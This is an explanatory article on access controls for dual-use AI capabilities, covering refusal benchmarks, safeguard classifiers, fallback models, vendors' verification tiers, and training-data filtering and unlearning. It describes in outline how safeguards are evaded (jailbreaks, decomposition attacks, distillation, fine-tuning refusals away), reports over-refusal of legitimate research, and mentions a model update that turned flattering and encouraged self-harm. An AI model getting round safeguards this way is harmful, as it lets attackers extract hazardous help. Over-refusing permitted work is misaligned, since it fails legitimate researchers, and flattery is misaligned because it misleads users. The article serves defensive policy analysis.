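# Withholding dangerous AI capabilities by default and restoring them for vetted users

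## What does it mean to withhold a capability and restore it for some users?

Large AI models can answer questions and carry out tasks in biology, chemistry and computer security that used to require a specialist. Much of this ability is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge could help one person develop a vaccine or repair a program and help another spread a disease or break into a network. Developers have often made their models refuse risky requests, whoever sends them. Another option is to withhold the riskiest capabilities by default and restore them for users the developer has vetted.

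Suppose somebody asks a model which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs to know this to decide what a vaccine should target, but a stranger with bad intentions might want it as one step towards a virus that evades immunity. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) uses this question to illustrate the dilemma. The harm in answering some requests depends on who is asking and why, and the text of the request doesn't reliably reveal either.

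### Why content alone does not settle the matter

A system that looks only at content has to give both people the same reply. Refusing fails the researcher (an over-refusal), while answering may help the stranger (an under-refusal). Even an under-refusal that looks trivial because the answer may be in a textbook can contribute to harm, since a patient attacker can split a plainly harmful question into a series of mundane ones and assemble the answers afterwards. Researchers call this a decomposition attack. Asking users to explain themselves doesn't help much, because anyone can type a false explanation.

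Current models handle this grey zone very differently. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) sent the same 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models and found refusal rates between 0.1% and 94.6%. Some of that spread comes from lax models, because three of them failed to refuse even the prompts the researchers wrote as clear cases for refusal. The rest suggests that developers set very different thresholds for refusal.

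*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested what triggers a refusal by giving AI agents 61 legitimate tasks adapted from published research, many with alarming vocabulary, and 46 invented tasks with innocuous wording and a hazard hidden in the attached data. Across 16 configurations, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every configuration refused the legitimate tasks more often. Configurations that refused more of one kind also tended to refuse more of the other (a correlation of 0.91), which suggests that the filters react to words rather than to the underlying biology. Better filters could fix part of this, since a careful reader could have found the hazards in the files, but the question about surface proteins contains nothing further for a filter to find.

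Some researchers would still judge requests without considering who is asking. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue that a refusal policy should rest on the technical substance of a request rather than on stated intent. They rate each request on five dimensions: its contribution to an attack, the risk of that attack, its technical complexity, its value to defenders, and how often legitimate users would make such a request. Like Wybitul, they distrust what users claim about themselves, but they ignore those claims, while Wybitul would replace them with something harder to fake. The frequency dimension includes some information about users, but only as an average over everyone who might ask. A policy based on that average can be right for most people and still give the vaccine researcher and the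 stranger the same answer.

### Weights, training and who holds the model

A model of this kind is a neural network, which consists of many simple processing units arranged in layers, with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, recorded as a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how training sets the weights. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio (the training data), and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set of data, for example to make the model better with radiological images or to make it decline harmful requests. It costs far less than pre-training. A developer can add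 a safeguard by fine-tuning, and anyone else who has the weights can remove it the same way.

A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, and users reach it over the internet through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. The provider can therefore place safeguards between the user and the model. The most important is the safeguard classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks or redirects the risky ones. In tests by Wintermute and colleagues, such filters accounted for most refusals. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, they stopped 40% of the legitimate tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%.

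Users can get past these barriers with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In late 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts.

With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run the model privately. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that users can then switch off external filters, remove refusals by fine-tuning, and share copies, and that nobody can centrally monitor how those copies are used. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot roll back users' copies of gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model with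 more than three million downloads a month.

### Structured access

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argues that developers for a long time took too narrow a view of how to release models that might do harm, treating it as a question of which code, weights and findings to publish and which to withhold. Although withholding works for facts (a hospital can release some records and keep others private), it works badly for know-how, because there is "no sweet spot" at which people know enough for the good uses and too little for the bad ones.

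Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot built by Microsoft researchers. They worried about its offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Anyone who found a substitute for that code online could use the full model, while everyone else couldn't use it at all. A developer also can't take information back once it is published, and recipients can pass it on.

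Structured access means letting people use an AI system through a controlled service instead of giving them a copy. This is possible because people can use a model without being able to copy or inspect the file that contains it. Shevlane compares structured access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. An early example was GPT-3. OpenAI let approved customers query the model and build it into their products, under rules that allowed some uses, banned others and left the rest to case-by-case review.

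Such an arrangement needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may do what with the system, and can be built into the software or the procedure for getting access. A developer who doesn't want a language model to give medical diagnoses could strip medical text from the training data, or could leave the text in and turn away customers who want the model for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those limits by altering the model or building their own version of it. One threat is distillation, in which someone trains a second model on the first one's outputs so that it acquires the same abilities. A provider can make this harder by capping the number of queries.

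Both sets of controls are much easier to run on a cloud service. Users have no copy of the model to modify, and the provider can see what they do, cut off those who break the rules, offer different tiers to different users and change its mind later. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane connects the ability to change course to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects are already irreversible by the time they become apparent. A provider that can withdraw a capability has some protection against this problem.

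Developers have less control over copies of a model that run on users' own devices. Shevlane surveys licence keys, encrypted weights and models that perform well only when the user supplies a secret key, and describes the effort to control local copies as an uphill struggle. Some products still need a local copy, such as self-driving cars, which can't depend on a good internet connection.

The obvious objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the companies that run the services. Shevlane acknowledges this concern but responds that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. Shevlane also argues that handing out copies of the technology lets each recipient use it freely but gives nobody a say in how others use it. This is a fair point about open release, but under structured access the company remains in charge until a government or independent body starts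 setting the rules.

### Matching credentials to categories

Shevlane mentions tiers for different users without working out how a provider would assign them. Wybitul's framework attempts to do so with three parts: a list of risk categories for model outputs, a set of verified credentials for each user, and a rule that releases an answer only if the user's credentials meet the requirements of the answer's category. In Wybitul's pathogen biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for a common gene-editing technique require proof of identity, and the question about viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. The system would refuse grey-zone requests by default and tell users which credential would unlock the answer. If the classification was uncertain, it might let the model answer with extra logging and review.

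There is a strong case that verification reduces over-refusals. If the provider asks for it only where it would otherwise have refused, legitimate users are either refused as before or given a way to get an answer. But anyone who fools the check gets something the old system withheld from everybody, so the claim that no safety is lost depends on the check keeping out nearly everyone who would misuse the answer.

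Preventing under-refusals has a more direct downside, because it puts a barrier in front of answers that are freely available today. To estimate how much use this would affect, Wybitul took a dataset of a million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, sorted by topic, and counted the topics whose labels contained terms such as "virus" or "infect". They made up 0.85% of the total. For comparison, one existing safeguard classifier mistakenly refuses roughly 0.5% of queries. The small share is reassuring for the provider, but biologists would bear almost all of the friction. The dataset also covered only Claude's free and Pro plans, so it may be a poor guide to use by laboratories that reach the model through an API.

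Wybitul presents the framework as a high-level proposal, and most of it had not been built in 2025. Experts would first have to break dangerous projects into separate pieces of knowledge and judge each one. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists precursors as well as finished weapons, which suggests this is sometimes possible. But some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of pieces that legitimate work requires.

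Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, have since drafted categories for biology and written 542 test prompts for them. They would keep the top tier, a very narrow set of catastrophic topics, out of training data and closed to everyone except specially vetted people who test whether the removal worked. A middle tier of dual-use research would be open to verified scientists. Everything else, including high-level or commonly known information about risky topics, would stay open to all. That last rule might well cover Wybitul's own example, so two careful schemes could treat the same question very differently.

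Sorting answers into categories is difficult too. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models, and the one that refused the most prompts from the two restricted tiers (96.4%) also failed to answer nearly a quarter of the harmless prompts, mostly those close to the boundary. Wybitul suggests sorting with separate models for different users, specialised modules inside one model, or an external classifier, but nobody had tested any of these for this purpose when Wybitul wrote. The identity checks also raise problems, including privacy and the exclusion of researchers in countries that don't issue the required certificates.

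### Suppressed and absent capabilities

When a model refuses to discuss a subject, its weights usually still contain knowledge of it. The capability is suppressed, meaning that training or a filter keeps the knowledge from reaching the user. A capability is absent if the model never learned it, for instance because the developer removed the relevant material from the training data.

Unlearning, which means training a finished model to remove something it has learned, falls between the two. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, separates methods that aim to remove knowledge from methods that aim only to keep it out of the output. It notes that complete and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee even when removal is the goal.

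Researchers can tell the difference with a recovery test, which measures how much further training it takes to bring the capability back. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a model that had gone through a common unlearning procedure regained the target knowledge within 50 steps of fine-tuning, or about 13 million tokens (word fragments) of text on the subject. A model trained on strictly filtered data needed 350 steps and about 92 million tokens. Filtering therefore made recovery take roughly seven times as much training but did not prevent it, and Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards.

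The gap may also narrow. *RepSelect* (Sondej, 2026) attributes the weakness of existing unlearning methods to their editing parts of the model shared with harmless knowledge, which a little retraining easily restores. A more selective method reduced what models could answer after such retraining by 4 to 40 times as much as five standard methods did. *DETER* (2026) reports that filtering combined with suppressing a subject during pre-training made the subject substantially harder to relearn than filtering alone.

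Whether suppressing a capability is enough depends on who holds the weights. Users of a hosted service can't retrain the model unless the provider offers fine-tuning, so suppression may be enough as long as the filters work. It isn't enough once the weights are public. But suppression makes access easier to restore, because the provider can relax a filter for a vetted user, whereas a capability the model lacks has to come from somewhere else.

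### Where a developer can control access

The simplest method is to control access at the service level, where the provider runs one model for everybody and changes what the classifiers let through for each account. This needs no new training, but it works only for hosted models, and a jailbreak can still elicit capabilities that remain in the weights.

A developer can also keep a separate model for vetted users and give everyone else one that never learned the restricted material. Wybitul considers this design highly robust to attack, since no prompt can extract knowledge the model lacks, but impractical, because a provider might have to train and maintain dozens of models.

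Adapters or modules might avoid that expense. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, trained separately, that adds an ability to an existing model. A module is a part of the model, built in from the start of training, that the developer can switch on or off. Either could in principle give each user a different capability profile (the set of capabilities in that user's version of the model) without a full model for each.

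If a secret key locked the restricted capability, everyone could download the same weights, but only people with the key could use that capability. The methods in Shevlane's survey lock a whole model, which is easier than locking one capability and leaving the rest open.

Finally, a developer can filter the training data, which determines what the model's weights contain. Filtering affects every user alike, so the developer still needs a second model or an adapter to restore the knowledge for a vetted user such as a vaccine researcher.

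## How do AI companies do this today with hosted models?

Anthropic and OpenAI give vetted customers capabilities in cybersecurity and biology that other customers don't get. Anthropic relaxes the safeguards for them on a single model, which it sells as Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. OpenAI has done the same and has also offered approved customers different models that are more capable in the sensitive field or refuse less.

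By May 2025, Anthropic was letting some users access models without the classifiers that restricted everyone else's output, though it did not yet have a product for such exceptions. It vetted these users by hand, assessing whether each organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with Anthropic's policies and how well it protected its information.

### One model under two names

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software through Project Glasswing. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, the company had considered the model so disruptive that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a wider release. In June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public together with Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners.

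In its system card, a report on how it tested the model, Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of the same model with the same underlying weights. Anthropic has suppressed the ability to write exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to break into a system, for Fable users, but that ability is still in the weights.

Anthropic suppresses these capabilities mainly with safeguard classifiers, which look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. Anthropic included distillation because a rival could use this method to copy the model's abilities and release them without safeguards or access restrictions.

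### What happens to a flagged request

If a developer asked Fable 5 in June 2026 to write an exploit for a bug, a classifier would flag the request as cybersecurity and stop Fable from responding. Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model, would answer the request, and the developer would see a notice about the switch. Handing a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it is called fallback.

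Anthropic argues that a reply from Opus is a far better experience than an outright refusal. That is probably true for someone whose harmless question set off the classifier, since Opus 4.8 can answer most harmless questions well. It's less clear for the developer who wanted the exploit, because Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards and may also refuse.

In the early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and in those sessions Fable performed practically as well as Mythos. On benchmarks, Fable 5 scored close to Mythos 5 on subjects that didn't trigger the classifiers and close to Opus 4.8 on subjects that did. Fable is in effect two models under one name, with the classifiers determining which one responds.

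In Anthropic's own applications, the switch is mostly automatic. Developers who use the API have to set up the fallback themselves, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the November release.

Sending flagged requests to a weaker model protects against misuse only if that model is less capable in the restricted field or has good safeguards. Axios reported that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. But a company's second-best model also improves over time. By November 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. It was then sending flagged biology requests to Opus 5, but still sending flagged cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8.

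Anthropic's benchmark results suggest why it might want to keep the older model as the fallback. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. Mythos 5.1, the restricted model released in September, scored 61.7%. By that measure, falling back to Opus 5.5 without safeguards would have given every user more cybersecurity capability than Anthropic was withholding from them two months earlier.

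### Where Anthropic draws the line

The classifiers were broad at launch. The cybersecurity classifiers covered exploits and other stages of an attack, such as scouting a target or moving between computers inside a network. Anthropic's earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons, but Fable 5 fell back to Opus on most requests about biology or chemistry.

Anthropic said it made this change because it was concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. As an example, it described a test involving adeno-associated viruses, which researchers use to deliver gene therapies. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Anthropic hadn't trained its Mythos-class models for this task, but they outperformed sophisticated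 models built specifically for proteins. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

Anthropic knew that such a broad classifier would catch a great many harmless questions, but the alternative was to delay the model for all users and all subjects until it had a more precise classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) puts that delay at weeks or months.

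The August update described there shows how a company moves such a line. The classifier learns from a "constitution", a set of rules about which content is allowed. Anthropic rewrote the rules with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier on it. It then checked that the new version still caught harmful and dual-use requests in general. Anthropic also keeps a safety margin by deliberately blocking some content that is very likely harmless but close to the boundary.

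The update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, mostly by letting through questions about health and ordinary education. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecule design still went to Opus 5. A vaccine researcher asking Wybitul's question about viral surface proteins would presumably still have got the weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

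In cybersecurity, the company changed the policy as well as the precision of the filter. Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, may look for vulnerabilities in software but may not develop exploits for them. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, several kinds of dual-use work still go to an Opus model, including penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and searching for flaws in compiled programs without the readable source code. A defender working on a single program can therefore ask Fable to find a weakness, but needs approval before asking it to show that an attacker could exploit it.

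With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also limited how new API accounts can edit earlier parts of a conversation, which blocked a publicly known distillation technique.

### What a Mythos user gets

When a Glasswing partner using Mythos 5 asked for an exploit, the request went to the model itself. Anthropic kept the weights and price the same but changed the set of classifiers between the user and the model.

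It lifts the safeguards separately for each field. Its June plan was to give biologists Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity safeguards in place. An approved immunologist who asked for an exploit would therefore get the same fallback as any member of the public. One set of weights can support several capability profiles this way, though these profiles are much coarser than the ones Wybitul proposed.

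The model keeps the refusals Anthropic trained into it even when the classifiers are removed. In the company's tests, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use tasks about as often as Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. The drawback is that approved professionals still sometimes run into refusals and blocks when doing permitted work.

In June, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a jailbreak prompted the US government to impose export controls. Both models were available again by 1 July, with a new classifier aimed at that jailbreak (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

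Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September release again describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. At first only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, while Anthropic worked with the US government on extending access to more domestic and foreign partners. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they also share one underlying model, and organisations can apply for Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program or the Life Sciences Verification Program.

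Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models (Sonnet is a smaller line of Claude models), with safeguards designed for professional research and development. All other safeguards remain in place. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September.

The cyber programme is more elaborate. It used to offer one level of access to certain Opus and Sonnet models, but since October 2026 it has had three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes as follows.

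| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a suspected flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, development of exploits and attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure to test it, research on the most severe techniques | Organisations, after a review with the US government | Up to 25 |

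Every tier includes Mythos models, so users can now get the restricted model without having all its cyber safeguards lifted. A bug bounty hunter (someone who looks for security flaws in return for rewards) can apply for Defense Access with an ordinary paid subscription. In April, only the Glasswing group had a Mythos model. Its members now move to Specialized Access, the most permissive tier, and don't need new approval for the current models.

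With Opus and Sonnet included, Anthropic now restricts and restores capabilities across most of its model range. More models will probably need safeguards as the cheaper ones improve.

On the larger business plans and the API, an organisation's administrator assigns each access tier to particular roles or workspaces. Anthropic advises companies to give most security staff Defense Access and to keep the higher tiers for people whose work needs them. If an API customer exceeds the user limit for either of the two higher tiers, all its workspaces lose access to the programme until it is back within the limit.

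Anthropic gives customers some of the defensive value of Mythos 5.1 without letting them instruct the model freely. Its Claude Security product uses the model to scan code for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs for a person to review.

### OpenAI's more permissive models

OpenAI started its cyber scheme in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it described as its most capable so far in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) illustrates the dual-use dilemma with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code".

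OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing login details, and ran classifiers to detect suspicious activity. It warned that these measures might also affect developers and security professionals while it was adjusting them. Trusted Access for Cyber, which began as a pilot, gave users enhanced cyber capabilities in the general models based on their identity and trustworthiness. A higher, invite-only tier served security teams that needed more capable or less restricted models.

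OpenAI has since used separate names for its cyber variants, including GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios reported in June that the company gave unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners. Trusted users must still follow OpenAI's usage policies.

In Anthropic's November benchmark table, the CyScenarioBench result in the column for GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's most capable general models, comes from a model called GPT-6 Cyber. Similarly, the result in the column for Fable 5.2 comes from Mythos 5.2. Both companies' published cyber scores therefore belong to versions that most customers can't use. The scores aren't comparable, because each company used its own set of tasks.

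A separate name is weak evidence of separate weights, as Fable and Mythos show. A company might still want a separate model for vetted users, because further fine-tuning could weaken the trained refusals, which switching off a classifier can't do. But fine-tuning that model wouldn't remove what the general model had learned about attacking computers. OpenAI, for example, gave general users GPT-5.3-Codex, which it called its most cyber-capable model, with refusals and monitoring around it.

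By November 2026, OpenAI was taking applications for a scheme called Daybreak. *Request Daybreak Access* offers vetted business customers and cybersecurity practitioners OpenAI's "most capable models" for dual-use security work. At that date, the phrase presumably included GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If so, OpenAI restricts the use of these models in cybersecurity but lets anyone use them for other purposes. Daybreak would then be closer to the Fable and Mythos arrangement than to a separate cyber model.

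Daybreak members have to supply additional identification and details of their professional use. Approval lets them do riskier work. OpenAI doesn't expect these checks to prevent all misuse, and says they work in combination with its existing cyber safeguards.

OpenAI also uses both designs in biology. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is an application form for organisations that want to use OpenAI's mainline, general-purpose models for legitimate work in the life sciences. It directs organisations that need the company's most capable biology models to GPT-Rosalind, a separate offering for frontier research. GPT-Rosalind looks like the closest current equivalent to a separate model for vetted users, because it differs from the mainline models in ability and not only in permissions. Even so, OpenAI evidently considers its mainline models capable enough in biology to need their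 own vetted tier.

A third route, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is open to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. Under the program, the models may give more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocks output associated with weapons or other acute risks.

### What still applies to vetted users

None of these schemes gives customers a model with no safeguards. Anthropic's usage policy applies in full at every tier of its cyber programme. The company also prohibits some activities for all users, including extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it stops working) and the mass destruction of data or devices. It prohibits any request with a stated malicious intent too. Anthropic considers stated intent when it counts against the user, whereas Linder and colleagues wanted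 refusal decisions to disregard it.

Customers of OpenAI's mainline biology tier may use it only for the activities in their approved application, which can include vaccine development, diagnostics, public health work and supervised teaching. They agree to tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse or unauthorized access. They also have to cover certain costs if they breach the terms of use and third parties bring claims as a result. These terms give a university or company a reason to watch its own staff, though they can't stop a determined attacker.

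Anthropic treats work for clients separately, because vetting an organisation doesn't vet its customers. Approval covers security work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. A security firm that wants to use Claude on a client's systems needs further permission. The client of such a managed service receives only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. As of early December 2026, it didn't yet allow defensive products that let users prompt the model themselves.

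Monitoring also continues. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic announced that it would keep all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, even when customers reached them through another company's cloud service. It said it would log every time a person looked at the data, delete nearly all of it after 30 days, and not use it to train new Claude models or for anything unrelated to safety. Stored conversations let the company detect a decomposition attack, which a classifier that checks each request alone could easily miss.

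The retention rule was awkward for businesses with zero data retention, an agreement under which the provider stores none of their prompts or answers. Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers to address this. The data stays in cloud storage that the customer controls, and automated safety monitoring runs there. If something needs human review, the customer does it by default instead of Anthropic.

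Having customers review suspicious conversations from their own accounts should work well against a rogue employee or a stolen password, because the customer wants to catch those too. It offers less protection against an organisation that obtained its approval dishonestly, since the people reviewing a conversation might be the ones who wrote it. Protection would then depend largely on the automated monitoring and the original vetting.

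Enterprise Frontier Safeguards also wasn't generally available at the start of December. In the meantime, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention, and organisations with this exemption can use the cyber programme's models on the same terms for internal work. This leaves a gap in the scheme because, although classifiers can check requests as they arrive without storing them, no one can later review a month of conversations that the company hasn't kept.

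Much of this access runs through platforms owned by other companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose systems affect how well the rules work. Customers of Google's Agent Platform have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use. The cyber programme requires human review of automated safety flags by default, but Amazon's Bedrock service didn't support it. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* therefore limited the programme on Bedrock to customers with a retention exemption.

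Finally, the providers can take access away. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw a customer's access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI's biology terms go further and let the company take any action it considers necessary for safety or for its business, including suspending access without a refund or adding new conditions. Both can do this quickly because the customer never has the weights. However, a customer who loses access keeps the answers already received.

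## Can dangerous knowledge be left out of a model and added back later?

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos share one set of weights, so the public model still contains the abilities that Anthropic withholds from the public. Filtering the training data keeps such abilities out of the weights, but the developer then needs a way to add them back for vetted users such as vaccine researchers.

### How filtering works

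The training data for a large model can include hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read, so developers label them by machine. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter with two stages. They used a language model to compile a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology, then searched every training document for those terms. About 92% contained fewer than two of them and stayed in without further checks. The rest went to a small classifier trained to tell threat-related text from ordinary biology, and the filter removed any document that scored above a set threshold. Because so few documents reached the classifier, it needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

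A developer who wants to be stricter can skip the classifier and drop everything the keyword search finds. This removes more of the dangerous text, but also harmless papers that use words such as "pathogen".

Filters can also work on single tokens instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that this gives a better trade-off between what the model loses and what it keeps, works better on larger models and doesn't need perfect labels. The method is still imprecise, because the classifier finds text related to a subject, while the developer wants to remove the ability to use that subject dangerously.

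Filtering resists extraction better than refusals do because an attacker who gets past all of a filtered model's refusals still has to teach it the subject. EleutherAI, the research group behind much of the study, writes in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to help with something it has no knowledge of.

### Experiments on language models

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on the full data and the others on filtered versions of it. The strong filter used only the keyword list and removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase with more specialised text. A weaker filter added the classifier in the final phase and removed only about 5% of the documents there.

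To measure the effect, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of fairly harmless knowledge that serves as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. Models can do well on it without knowing much, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

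On that second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but slightly higher than models protected by circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of a dangerous subject. Neither method noticeably damaged general knowledge.

Filtering outperformed safeguards added after training in the recovery test, in which O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as the best of those safeguards. Circuit breaking failed quickly even when the researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. Companies often fine-tune open models for their own purposes, so they could remove such a safeguard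 by accident.

Measured in tokens, the 10,000-step result is roughly three times better than the 350 steps that *Beyond Data Filtering* reported for a strictly filtered model. The gap in steps is much larger because each step in that study covered far more text.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it is also not a large amount in absolute terms. Somebody who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run several thousand. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing for one such run costs about $50 if the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think the text may be the real obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they cover only proxy knowledge. If they are right, filtering protects much better where good material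 is scarce and needs experts to assemble than where anyone can download it.

The study also found that filtering, however thorough, does not stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. The researchers had Claude write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. A model connected to a search engine could therefore look up what it never learned. A person with the same search engine could often find the page without the model's help, so the added risk may be small. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the supplied text, which suggests combining it with filtering, but no combination withstood both further training and supplied text.

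Filtering probably doesn't suit every kind of harm. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts, which come from a small share of the documents, are easier to keep out than general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply. By the same reasoning, filtering may work poorly for parts of cybersecurity, since writing an exploit relies heavily on ordinary programming skill.

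Anthropic's own experiment had a more modest result. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) scored training documents for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed the highest-scoring ones and trained a medium-sized model on the rest. The filtered model answered 30.8% of the questions on a weapons-related test correctly, compared with 33.7% for an unfiltered model. Guessing would get 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance. The filtered model showed no significant drop in general knowledge, code, prose, or harmless chemistry and biology.

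A one-third reduction is small for a safeguard against weapons of mass destruction. But the unfiltered model already scored close to chance, so it is hard to predict how much filtering would lower a stronger model's score. The team also left for future work the question of whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge.

Chen and colleagues' experience with labelling shows how hard it is to choose a filter. They had no labelled examples of harmful documents, so they used Claude to write some. On these examples, a large model following written instructions was the best classifier, just ahead of a much smaller fine-tuned one, but it was too expensive to run on the whole dataset. They then tried a filter that combined the two, and the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the weapons test than one trained without filtering. They suspect the filter failed because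 real training documents differ too much from the ones Claude wrote. Developers may therefore have to train a model on the filtered data to find out whether a filter works.

Companies have published little else about their filters. OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about this stage of training, partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright. O'Brien and colleagues found no developer that had explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result.

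### Models of proteins and genomes

Some models learn from biological sequences instead of text. A protein language model learns which building blocks tend to occur together in proteins, and a genome language model does the same for the letters of DNA. Scientists use them to predict what a mutation will do or to design new molecules. Developers usually release these models with open weights, and filtering the training data is the main safeguard.

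Two well-known examples are ESM3-open, a protein model, and Evo 2, a genome model trained on about nine trillion DNA letters. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of ESM3-open removed sequences unique to viruses from the training data, along with sequences from an official list of dangerous agents and toxins. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria.

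Both exclusions had an effect. ESM3-open became substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, with little change for other proteins. Evo 2's predictions for proteins from human viruses did not correlate with how well the mutated proteins worked in laboratory tests. Evo 2 also had high perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next item in a sequence, on the excluded kind of genome. Black and colleagues measured a median of 3.83 on a set of human-infecting viruses, while guessing at random among the four DNA letters would score 4. They had shortened the stretch of DNA the model could read at once, which may have made its score slightly worse.

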